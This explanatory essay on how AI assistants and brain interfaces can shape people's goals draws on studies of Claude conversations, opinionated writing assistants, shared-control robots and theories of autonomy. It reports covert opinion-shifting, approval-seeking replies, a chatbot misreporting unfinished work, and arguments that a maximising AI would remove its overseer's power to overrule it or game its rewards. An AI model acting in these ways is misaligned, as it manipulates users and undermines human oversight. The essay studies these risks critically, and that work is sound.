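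A recommender can still have a large influence on which goals people pursue by selecting among the wants they already have. A woman may want both to learn Spanish and to watch videos of street fights. If she clicks on fights more often, a system trained on clicks will show her more of them, and she will spend more of her evenings watching them, although neither want has changed. A system that gave more weight to the lessons would lead her to spend more of that time on Spanish. A randomised test would show a large effect on how she spent her time, even if surveys before and after found no change in her preferences.

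## How often do chat assistants take over people's value judgements?

People often ask chat assistants whether a friend treated them badly or whether they should leave a partner. Such questions call for *value judgements*, which are judgements about what is right, good or worth putting first. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that people were handing over these judgements, and found a severe risk of this in about 1 conversation in 2,100. But their method detects people who openly ask the assistant to decide, and experiments with writing assistants show that AI can also change people's opinions without their asking or noticing.

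### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, rather than passing preferences.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting jobs before wildlife when she would normally do the opposite. Or she might be short of time, ask it to draft a public comment, and submit one that doesn't express her position. Only the pressure to put jobs first changes what she considers a good outcome, but all three could lead her to act in a way she later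 regrets.

### How software rated the conversations

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. The researchers didn't read them, to protect users' privacy. Instead, an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical requests, which left about 110,000. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on all three measures and summarised what had happened. Software then grouped similar summaries and wrote a description of each group for the researchers to read.

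The table shows how often each rating occurred, according to Anthropic.

| What the assistant might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For value judgements, "mild" means the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a question of values. "Moderate" means she regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, and "severe" means she systematically leaves moral judgement to it. Severe ratings for actions are rare partly because they require someone to hand over many decisions in several areas of life.

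### What "potential" means

These are rates of *disempowerment potential*, meaning that the conversation could have distorted someone's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers usually couldn't tell whether it did, because a transcript rarely shows what a person's real values are. They compare this to seeing a doctor. Doctors control access to medicines and know more than their patients, so they could override what a patient wants, but many don't.

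The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 48 of every 100,000 conversations and of distorted actions in about 18, but none of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Changed values would be especially hard to detect this way, because someone who has come to share the assistant's priorities would have no reason to complain. The researchers also had no confirmed example of a distorted value judgement to test their classifier on.

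A low rate can still involve many people. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,100 would mean about 48,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort value judgements. The number of people would be smaller if some had several such conversations, which the study can't show because it examined each conversation separately.

### Relationships, illness and scripted messages

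The risk depends heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three measures, compared with about 5% each for health and wellness and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of all conversations. An assistant that behaved exactly like Claude but attracted fewer programmers would therefore have a higher overall rate.

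Sharma and colleagues describe one group of conversations in which users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. Users seemed to send these messages with few changes and came back for the next one. In another group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

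Users who handed over value judgements often asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or how to judge a partner. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users rarely pushed back. Anthropic emphasises that these users were not passive victims, since they asked for the verdicts Claude gave. Sharma and colleagues also accept that deferring to someone isn't always harmful. But a person who asks whether her partner is manipulative may want help thinking it through, and a confident label from an assistant that has heard only her side could end that thinking early.

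The researchers also rated four *amplifying factors*, conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. At the severe level, vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, emotional attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it for daily life in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as an authority in 1 in 3,900. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. Disempowerment potential was generally higher where these factors were stronger. However, the same model rated the factors and disempowerment potential from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may have received high ratings on everything.

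### How users rated these conversations

To study users' reactions and changes over time, Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on a distorted value judgement or against their own values, but it stayed high when people had adopted false beliefs.

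This fall in ratings is weaker evidence that people changed their minds than it seems. The ratings before and after acting come from different people, and the classifier often counted someone as having acted because they expressed regret. People who say they regret a conversation tend to rate it badly.

The high ratings beforehand matter more, because training on user approval can reward whatever earns them. The researchers tested Anthropic's *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training by how much people are expected to prefer them. On 360 invented prompts, selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The model therefore didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but it didn't counteract that preference either.

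In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the increase was gradual, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have left users with fewer simple failures to report, so that personal conversations made up more of the feedback. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within those topics.

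### What the classifier can't show

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable agreement on a subjective question, but it isn't precise enough to confirm a rate of 1 in 2,100, or about 700 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly rated just 1 in 300 of the 110,000 conversations it examined as "severe", about half of those 700 would be false alarms. A test on 50 conversations can't rule out such an error rate. The count could also be too low, because the first filter wrongly removed about 12% of the relevant conversations in a separate check.

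The data also come from one company's product, and that company's researchers led the study. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users. Anthropic has released several new models since December 2025 and says flattery has declined with each generation, so today's rates may differ.

A bigger problem for working out who sets the goals is that the classifier counts how often people hand over judgements, not how the assistant affects those judgements. A woman who asks Claude whether to forgive her sister is counted even if she gets the answer she would have reached anyway. The analysts who adopted an agent's measure of productivity in Anthropic's trial would probably not have been counted, because their conversations would have looked technical. To measure this kind of influence, researchers have to control which side the AI takes.

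### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

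Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published two more experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote alone. Another could press a key to accept suggestions of about 24 words, all favouring the tests. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

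People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone, on a scale from 1 (against) to 5 (in favour). That is about an eighth of the scale's range. Reading the arguments as a list had less effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, although they may have differed from the control group to begin with.

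In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who saw biased AI suggestions moved towards the AI's side, but those of the control group did not.

About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in their views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that nothing they tried had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you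 write*.

It is unclear how long these shifts last, or whether they reflect a change in values. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, or the AI's arguments may have come to mind more easily in the survey. If the second was the main cause, the effect might fade within days. The researchers also deliberately made the assistant one-sided, so we can't infer from the half-point shift how much ordinary autocomplete changes people's opinions.

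### Assistants that nobody told to take sides

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested assistants that weren't told which side to argue. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version based on the person's paragraph, their bullet points or only a rating of how much they agreed. The participants could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

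Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the writers had used it. Most writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, someone who publishes a paragraph more extreme than her real position has acted out of line with her values, even if her opinion hasn't changed. But people sometimes write more timidly than they think, and the AI's stronger version could then reflect their views more accurately.

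Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions sound more extreme didn't lead them to edit more or to choose the AI's version less often. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either. The researchers then had the AI write several versions and used a program trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. This more than halved the exaggeration, but writers preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The selected paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident, and people had liked those qualities. A company that chose its writing assistant by user preference would therefore tend to keep the one that exaggerates more.

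### Why people feel in control

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased AI assistant, and showed each person a replay of their writing session during the interview. The writers felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. But suggestions appeared whenever they paused to think, so they often started judging the AI's idea before they had finished forming their own. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

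Suppose a writer would agree with any of ten arguments about social media, five for it and five against. If the assistant shows her only the five against, she may accept them all and write a critical essay without approving a sentence she disagrees with. She can reject any suggestion, but the assistant has chosen which ones she considers.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People wrote more about the topics that the AI suggested, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. But the AI based its suggestions on what people had already typed. The topics would have matched to some extent anyway, so this isn't conclusive evidence of influence. The 2026 experiments provide better evidence because they compared the opinions of people who had a biased assistant with those of people who wrote alone.

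### Daily users who say AI gives them more agency

People who use AI every day often say that it gives them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, based on video diaries and long interviews at home or work. The most common experience was a stronger sense of agency, which the paper defines as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. One man had known so little about support for his autistic son that he didn't know what to ask. After using AI, he felt able to judge clinicians' expertise.

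These gains mattered more to people than the AI's mistakes. A business owner called Rhonda (a pseudonym) asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. Its replies repeatedly described the work as nearly finished, but it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

These accounts are a serious objection to treating all reliance on AI as a loss of control. Someone who has left a cult or learned to question a doctor can do things she couldn't do before, and a study of single conversations would miss this. But the researchers chose people who used AI every day, so they were less likely to interview anyone who had stopped using it because it made them feel less capable. Google funded the study, and its participants are not a representative sample. Many participants worried that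 AI was weakening their own abilities, and few felt that it gave them more say over institutions or the technology itself. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory.

People can also feel more capable while having less say over their aims. Beacock and colleagues asked whether people felt able to do more, while the writing experiments measured whether people's opinions moved towards the AI's. An assistant could help someone write a much better letter to her local council and also change what she asks for. She would notice that the letter was better but have no easy way to notice that her request had changed. Similarly, most analysts in Anthropic's trial felt that the agent's choices were their own.

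The two kinds of evidence are hardest to reconcile for people in difficult circumstances. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rises with vulnerability, but Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives used AI for more sensitive problems and reported the largest gains. One participant, Angela, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from friends and family, credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. If the chatbot had told her outright to leave, a classifier like Sharma and colleagues' would probably have flagged the conversation, even if, on reflection, she wanted to leave. Researchers could learn more by asking people like Angela about their decisions again a year later, after showing them the old conversation and the best case for the choice they didn't make.

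## If person and machine work as one system, whose goals are they?

The people who asked Claude whether to leave their partners knew they were consulting something other than themselves. Elon Musk hopes to make that distinction less clear. He helped found the brain-implant company Neuralink in the belief that an AI connected closely enough to a brain would become part of the person, who would then have less to fear from it. Even if the two became one person, we could still ask which part set the goals, because a single person can have conflicting goals, such as wanting to smoke and wanting to quit, and something still decides between them.

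### The case for merging

Tim Urban set out the argument in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, published on Wait But Why in 2017 after he interviewed Musk. In its picture of the brain, the cortex, the outer layer that does most of our reasoning, lies above the limbic system, an older set of structures linked to emotions and urges. In remarks collected by organism.earth, Musk says the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system" and uses most of its computing power to keep it happy. If so, the brain is already an example of a clever system working for a simpler one.

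Musk wants to add an AI to the brain as a third layer, which would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. Urban points out that a hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Someone whose AI layer solved a problem would likewise feel that she had solved it herself, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an internal conflict.

Musk thinks this depends on the speed of the connection. Typing on a phone with two thumbs is so slow that a much faster AI would carry on by itself, and he thinks an AI that remains separate from us is more likely to turn on us. He also expects that if billions of people had their own AI layers, the future would reflect the sum of what those people wanted, and no single person or machine could easily dominate.

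Urban found the argument attractive but only sometimes understood what it would mean for the AI to be him. He asked Musk whether a faster connection would be enough, since computers process information so much faster than people do. Musk said it wouldn't solve every problem but was a step in the right direction.

The safety of having many merged people depends on their AI layers differing from one another. The agent in Anthropic's trial nearly always made the same choices when left to itself. If a billion people merged with copies of one model, their combined goals would include that model's leaning a billion times.

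### A small part of the brain that trains a larger one

The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of all the brain's supposed layers, so the brain didn't evolve by adding a clever new layer on top of a primitive old one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, still divides the brain into two systems, but according to whether they learn from scratch. The *learning subsystem*, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex and cerebellum. It starts out producing useless signals and learns to produce useful ones. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*, which has innate reactions and drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the same division and compares the cortex to an untrained neural network that could learn to drive a car or produce language.

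The steering subsystem guides the learning system through rewards. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status, so similar learning systems end up pursuing very different things. The steering subsystem doesn't need to understand the plans it rewards. A chess champion's brainstem contains no knowledge of chess, but on Byrnes's account, even her wish to win ultimately depends on drives in the brainstem.

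Musk's analogy is therefore partly right. A small, simple system can govern a much more capable one that it doesn't understand, as a person with a superhuman AI partner would have to. But this works only while the simpler system controls the rewards that the stronger one learns from. If the hypothalamus could only send signals to the cortex, and the cortex were trained on some other reward, nothing would make the cortex act on those signals.

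People who use AI today don't meet this condition. The company that develops an AI system chooses its rewards and does most of the training before any customer uses it. Customers can give the system instructions, but it follows them only because the company trained it to. In the brain analogy, the company is the steering subsystem.

Giving the user control of the rewards would help, but a capable learner can often find ways to collect a reward without doing what the reward was for. Urban's essay, for example, describes a proposal to separate the pleasure of eating chocolate cake from nutrition, so that people could enjoy the taste while their bodies received something healthier. Sweetness is rewarding because it used to be a sign of useful food, and the learning subsystem has found a way to get the reward without the food. Most of us would welcome this. But if people merged with a smarter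 AI, the AI would be the one finding such tricks, and it could use them to get people's approval without doing what the approval was meant to reward.

Byrnes describes a similar problem with an AI that is rewarded based on the size of a bank balance. The AI might work well until it became capable enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website.

An implant that can send signals into the brain could also let the AI change the wants that are supposed to govern it. People might like some of these changes. Wait But Why imagines a device that turns down sugar cravings, but it also warns that a hacker could change how someone votes without her knowing.

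Medical devices already use software to adjust signals to the brain. In adaptive deep brain stimulation, an example from *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), a device reads a patient's brain activity and adjusts the stimulation to control a movement disorder. The essay supports cautious, narrow uses of AI in brain interfaces, partly because AI can make a device's decisions opaque. A patient can tell whether her tremor has stopped, but she would find it much harder to tell whether a device had changed her political opinions.

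### Would a faster connection help?

The clearest published criticism of merging is niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. Niplav could find no explanation of how merging would make AI safe. Most proposals seem to amount to faster interaction. A person with a keyboard can already supervise an AI in almost every way that a person with an implant could, only more slowly.

Faster supervision helps, but the benefit disappears if the machine speeds up by the same factor. A manager who can examine 20 of the 200 purchases her system proposes each day could examine 40 with an implant that doubled her speed. If next year's system proposed 400 a day, she would again be examining a tenth of them.

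As AI systems improve, the person also becomes the bottleneck, and a pair that has to wait for her may lose out to an AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person already tends to lower performance when the AI is the better partner. A company under pressure from competitors might therefore remove the person even if the AI would have kept obeying her.

The most serious objection is that the AI's goals may differ from the person's. If it pursues its own goals as hard as it can, it benefits from removing her ability to overrule it. The connection between them might make this easier if it lets the AI send signals into her brain. A connection that only reads her brain would avoid this danger, but the AI would still learn a lot about how to persuade her.

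This objection assumes that the AI is a maximiser, a system that always tries to get as much as possible of whatever it pursues. niplav states this assumption openly and makes it because researchers lack a good mathematical description of the alternatives. A system that did a limited task and then stopped would have much less reason to resist being overruled. Merging with it would be safer than merging with a maximiser because of how its developers had built it, and a person using it through a keyboard would get that safety too.

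Brain interfaces could also give a person some of the control over an AI's rewards that she now lacks. She could use one to rate possible outcomes quickly, and developers could train the AI on her ratings. She might also follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and notice a bad plan early. However, the brain may not store final aims separately from plans and habits, in which case an interface couldn't read them directly. After weighing these arguments, niplav valued brain-interface research for AI safety about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still preferred other approaches.

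### How a robot guesses what someone wants

Engineers have already built robots that combine their own commands with a person's into a single action, an approach called *shared control*. Someone with paralysis might steer a robot arm with a joystick or a brain interface, while software smooths the movement and closes the hand at the right moment.

To help, the robot has to work out what the person is trying to do. In the method that *Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) describes, the robot picks the most probable goal from a list of possible ones. It can estimate the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

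P(goal | command) ∝ P(command | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability the robot assigns to a goal before receiving any command. P(command | goal) is the probability that the person would give that command if she had that goal. The robot multiplies the two for each goal on its list, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

It then blends its own command with hers:

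(1 − α) × her command + α × the robot's command

When a shared-control system blends a user's commands with a robot's, a weight α sets the robot's share. If α is 0, the user has full control, and if α is 1, the robot does. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) warns that this simple formula is deceptive, because the right value of α depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how unsure the robot is. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that α should also depend on how confident the robot is in the user and in itself.

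In this invented example, a woman has a glass of water on her left and a mug of coffee on her right. She has chosen coffee on 90% of past mornings, so the robot starts with a 10% probability that she wants water. Her brain signals are noisy, so the interface reads "left" 70% of the time when she wants water and 30% of the time when she wants coffee. The robot sets α to the difference between the two probabilities, so it takes more control when it is more certain. Today she wants water, and the interface reads "left" every time.

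| "Left" commands so far | Probability that she wants water | α | Movement of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.59 | Right, at 18% of full speed |
| 2 | 38% | 0.25 | Left, at 51% of full speed |
| 3 | 59% | 0.17 | Left, at full speed |
| 4 | 77% | 0.53 | Left, at full speed |

Her first command moves the arm the wrong way, and she has to repeat it twice before the robot's estimate favors water. If she had chosen coffee on 99% of past mornings, she would have needed six commands. On most mornings the prior helps her, because it stops a misread signal from sending the arm to the wrong drink. But when she wants something unusual, she has to give more commands to get it.

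The list of goals restricts her more than the prior does. Suppose she wants her phone, which is behind the glass, but the phone isn't on the list. Its prior is zero, and no command can raise it, since zero times anything is zero. Each "left" instead counts as evidence that she wants water, so she loses control as she repeats the command. After seven of them, the robot assigns a 98% probability to the water, and her share of the control has fallen below 5%.

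An experimenter who compared mornings when the arm's user wanted water with mornings when she wanted coffee would find that the user's influence was close to 1. If the experimenter compared water with the phone, her influence would be close to 0, because the phone isn't on the list of goals and the arm would go to the glass either way. The user chooses freely between the listed goals, but whoever wrote the list decided what they were.

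The robot can also reinforce its own guesses. If it treated the arm's movement to the right as her doing, it would assign a higher probability to her wanting coffee. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, prevent this by counting only the user's commands as evidence. But the robot's guess can still influence those commands. When she sees the arm heading for the coffee, she may decide that coffee will do and steer towards it. The robot would count her steering as evidence for its guess, and its prior the next time she uses it might favour coffee even more.

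Javdani and colleagues also designed a robot that helps before it is sure of the goal. If moving forward brings the hand closer to both objects the user might want, it moves forward. In their user study, people finished faster and with less effort than they did with a simpler robot that guessed one goal and blended its commands with theirs. Yet people tended to prefer the simpler robot, and mentioned a trade-off between control and speed. This surprised the researchers, since earlier studies had linked satisfaction to finishing quickly. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, describes the same tension, in which too little help leaves the user with a lot of work and too much can weaken her sense of control.

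Newer robots may not have a written list of goals. *SAPS* (2026) blends a user's commands with movements that a pretrained model generates from camera images and instructions. Such a model could probably handle many more goals than a programmer would think to list. But movements that were rare in its training data would presumably act like goals with a low prior, and nobody could identify them by reading a list.

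### A brain interface with a copilot

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a small experiment with a system that reads brain activity through a cap, without surgery. Software turned the signals into movements of a cursor or robot arm, while an AI "copilot" used a camera to infer what the user was trying to do and helped guide the movement.

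Four people tested it, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down. They had to move the cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for at least half a second, then use the arm to move four blocks to set positions. All four completed both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that the copilot increased the target hit rate 2.1 times for the participants without paralysis and 3.9 times for the paralysed man. He couldn't complete the block task without it, but with it he had a 93% success rate and took about six and a half minutes.

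Because the machine did much of the work, this man could reliably achieve goals that had been out of reach, which gave him more control in Chin and colleagues' sense. His is one of the clearest cases of a machine helping a person pursue a goal by taking over the work of reaching it.

However, the researchers had set the goals in advance. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of eight targets, and even a noisy signal can supply that much information if the AI fills in the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a user wanted something other than those eight targets. The review lists environments with unknown targets as a topic for future research. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the study had only four participants.

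Musk's much faster connection is further off. In 2017 he expected people without disabilities to be using such devices in about eight to ten years. In September 2025, UCLA Samueli described surgical implants as still limited to small pilot trials. Musk had wanted people to merge with AI before it got too far ahead, but AI has advanced much faster than the implants.

A person can also state the goal and leave the machine to plan the movements. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, describes a system that offers several levels of involvement, from direct control to goal-setting, and says that giving the machine more autonomy can reduce users' workload without making them less accurate. Someone who can say "bring me the phone" is in a better position than the woman whose robot has to guess, provided the system accepts requests its designers didn't foresee.

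### Does the mind end at the skull?

Some philosophers think a device can be part of a person's mind without being implanted. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for a visitor who recalls the address, and that he therefore believed the museum was there even before he looked it up.

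Clark and Chalmers didn't think every object we use is part of our minds. They counted Otto's notebook as part of his because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what is written in it. He also consciously accepted each entry at some point, which is why it is there, though they weren't sure this last condition was necessary.

The last condition matters a great deal for AI, because an assistant on someone's phone can easily meet the first three and still produce ideas that its user has never considered. The analysts in Anthropic's trial, for example, hadn't already accepted yield per dollar and stored it in the agent. Without the last condition, an analyst's automatic trust in the agent's new suggestions could help make the agent part of her mind, yet Shaw and Nave call that same trust cognitive surrender.

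In a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems that combine their brains with outside resources. This is a good reply to the objection that relying on a machine is unnatural, but it doesn't settle whether a particular machine serves the person using it.

Psychologists often distinguish System 1, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Massimo Chiriatti and colleagues have proposed adding a *System 0*, in which AI selects and arranges information before a person starts to think about it. A recommender system does this when it selects which posts a user will see. She may reason carefully about every post and still never learn which ones it left out. But the idea has not had a direct experimental test, and it's unclear that AI's role requires a new "system", since newspaper editors have long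 made similar selections.

Gutoreva and colleagues use System 0 to argue that developers should align the person and the AI as one system. *Aligning* an AI usually means making its goals and behaviour match what people want. Developers who take that approach assume that people's wants and thinking stay fixed while they adjust the machine. If the AI affects what someone notices and how she reasons, she may lose the ability to supervise it, and a test of the AI alone wouldn't reveal this. Gutoreva and colleagues therefore want person and machine to keep each other in check, which they call *co-regulation*.

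They are right that testing the machine alone isn't enough. The 86% figure from Anthropic's trial, for example, describes what analysts did with an agent, so testing either one separately couldn't have produced it. But developers can make a person and a machine agree by changing either one. If a recommender has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, its recommendations match his views because it changed them. How well the two work together doesn't determine which goals the pair should serve, so anyone who wants to align it still has to choose them.

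Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that terms such as co-regulation are hard to measure. They also note that their theories come mostly from Western countries, where people tend to think of the self as an individual. In a culture where families make many decisions together, it might seem less strange for other people to help set a person's goals, and it might be harder to tell her goals from theirs.

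### Who else benefits from the machine?

An AI system also differs from Otto's notebook because the company that runs it can change it overnight, as OpenAI did when an update made ChatGPT much more flattering. That company may earn more if its users stay longer or buy what the system recommends. The company that made Otto's notebook can't rewrite his entries and earns nothing from where he decides to go.

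Describing such a system as part of the self can hide this conflict of interest. A customer can ask a salesman who recommends a hotel what he earns from the booking. But if Musk's third layer recommended the hotel, she might experience the recommendation as a sudden wish to stay there. The company would have just as much to gain, and she would have no one to question. Talking about "the pair" creates a milder form of this problem because it leaves out the company that trained the AI.

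This can happen without the company intending it. Buijsman and colleagues cite research by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans on recommender systems that show people polarising political content early on, which makes later recommendations more successful. They suggest that such systems may shift users' values for economic gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans used simulated users, so their research shows how the incentive works but not how strong the effect is on real people.

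On the other hand, treating a device as part of a person might protect that person better. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If so, stealing Otto's notebook would be more like assault than theft, and a company that secretly changed an assistant's advice to increase sales would be tampering with its customer's mind. This argument is useful only if customers can find out about the change, and a law could require companies to disclose it whether or not the assistant counted as part of the customer's mind.

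### Three standards for a goal of one's own

If a person can adopt a machine's goals without noticing, what she wants now may not be her own goal. Philosophers disagree about what else would make it hers, and have considered where the goal came from, whether she endorses it and whether she can still change it.

Under the simplest version of the first standard, a goal is hers if it began with her. This would rule out goals that a machine planted, but also most others, since we get our goals from parents, friends, books and the language we grew up speaking. A child who came to love maths because of an AI tutor would have to regard that love as not her own.

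In historical accounts of autonomy, such as the philosopher John Christman's, a goal is instead the person's own if it developed in an acceptable way. This is more plausible, but Buijsman and colleagues note that there is little agreement on which ways are acceptable. Their own minimum condition is that the person could become aware of the change, which would rule out hidden influence but allow open pressure.

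The second standard is reflective endorsement. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin held that a motive is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. The child who loves maths easily meets this standard. So does an addict who has thought about his addiction and wants to remain an addict, a result many people find hard to accept.

Endorsement has two weaknesses when a machine is involved. Someone whose values have changed may approve of the change, as the converted Bob does, and people can't endorse an influence they haven't noticed. Buijsman and colleagues report that in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of participants noticed the writing assistant's bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30% noticed when it contradicted that opinion.

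On the third standard, a goal is a person's own if she could still revise it in response to new reasons or experience. This doesn't require a pure origin, and it explains what is wrong with Bob's new beliefs if he can no longer take evidence against them seriously. But people often don't want to be able to revise their deepest goals. A recovering gambler may ask his bank to block payments to casinos permanently, and most parents would refuse to consider whether to keep caring about their children.

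A person can also be too easily swayed. The analysts who gave up their first view when the agent disagreed could clearly revise it, but their revisions followed a coin flip.

The table applies the standards to four cases. The origin column uses the simple version, that the goal must begin with the person.

| Case | Did it begin with the person? | Would they endorse it on reflection? | Could they still revise it? |
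|---|---|---|---|
| A child learns to love maths from an AI tutor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bob becomes a committed conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | No |
| A gambler permanently blocks his own payments | Yes | Yes | No |
| An analyst adopts whichever measure the agent argues for | No | Perhaps | Yes |

None of the three tests in the table gives the answer most people would want in every case. Under the origin test, the child's love of maths doesn't count as the child's own. Under the endorsement test, Bob's conversion counts as his own. Under the revision test, the gambler's resolution doesn't count, but the analyst's borrowed measure does. Requiring a goal to pass all three tests doesn't help much, because that would still rule out the child's love of maths and the gambler's resolution.

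The standards are still useful for deciding what to check. Researchers who tell a user which way a machine leans and ask whether she endorses it should also check whether she could still act on it if she changed her mind. Where a goal came from matters most when someone who helped shape it profits from it, because they had a reason to give her that goal whether or not it was good for her.

Turning the machine off and asking what she wants may not reveal her own goals. Taking away an aid she relies on could stop her from thinking clearly, as it would for Otto without his notebook. The machine's influence may also remain. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute gave people a biased AI to help them classify medical images. People kept making the same kind of errors after the researchers took the AI away.

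A better test would be to reverse the machine's bias while the person is still using it and see whether her stated goal changes to match. Bob would probably keep his goal, however, so researchers would also need a record of what he wanted before he began using the machine.

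## Which designs keep the person's goals in charge?

Some designs protect people's goals by restricting the machine, with limits fixed in advance or penalties for shifting people's preferences. Others help a person form her own view and keep it while she works with the machine. They can take effect before she sees any advice, change the advice, check the result afterwards, or keep some decisions away from the machine.

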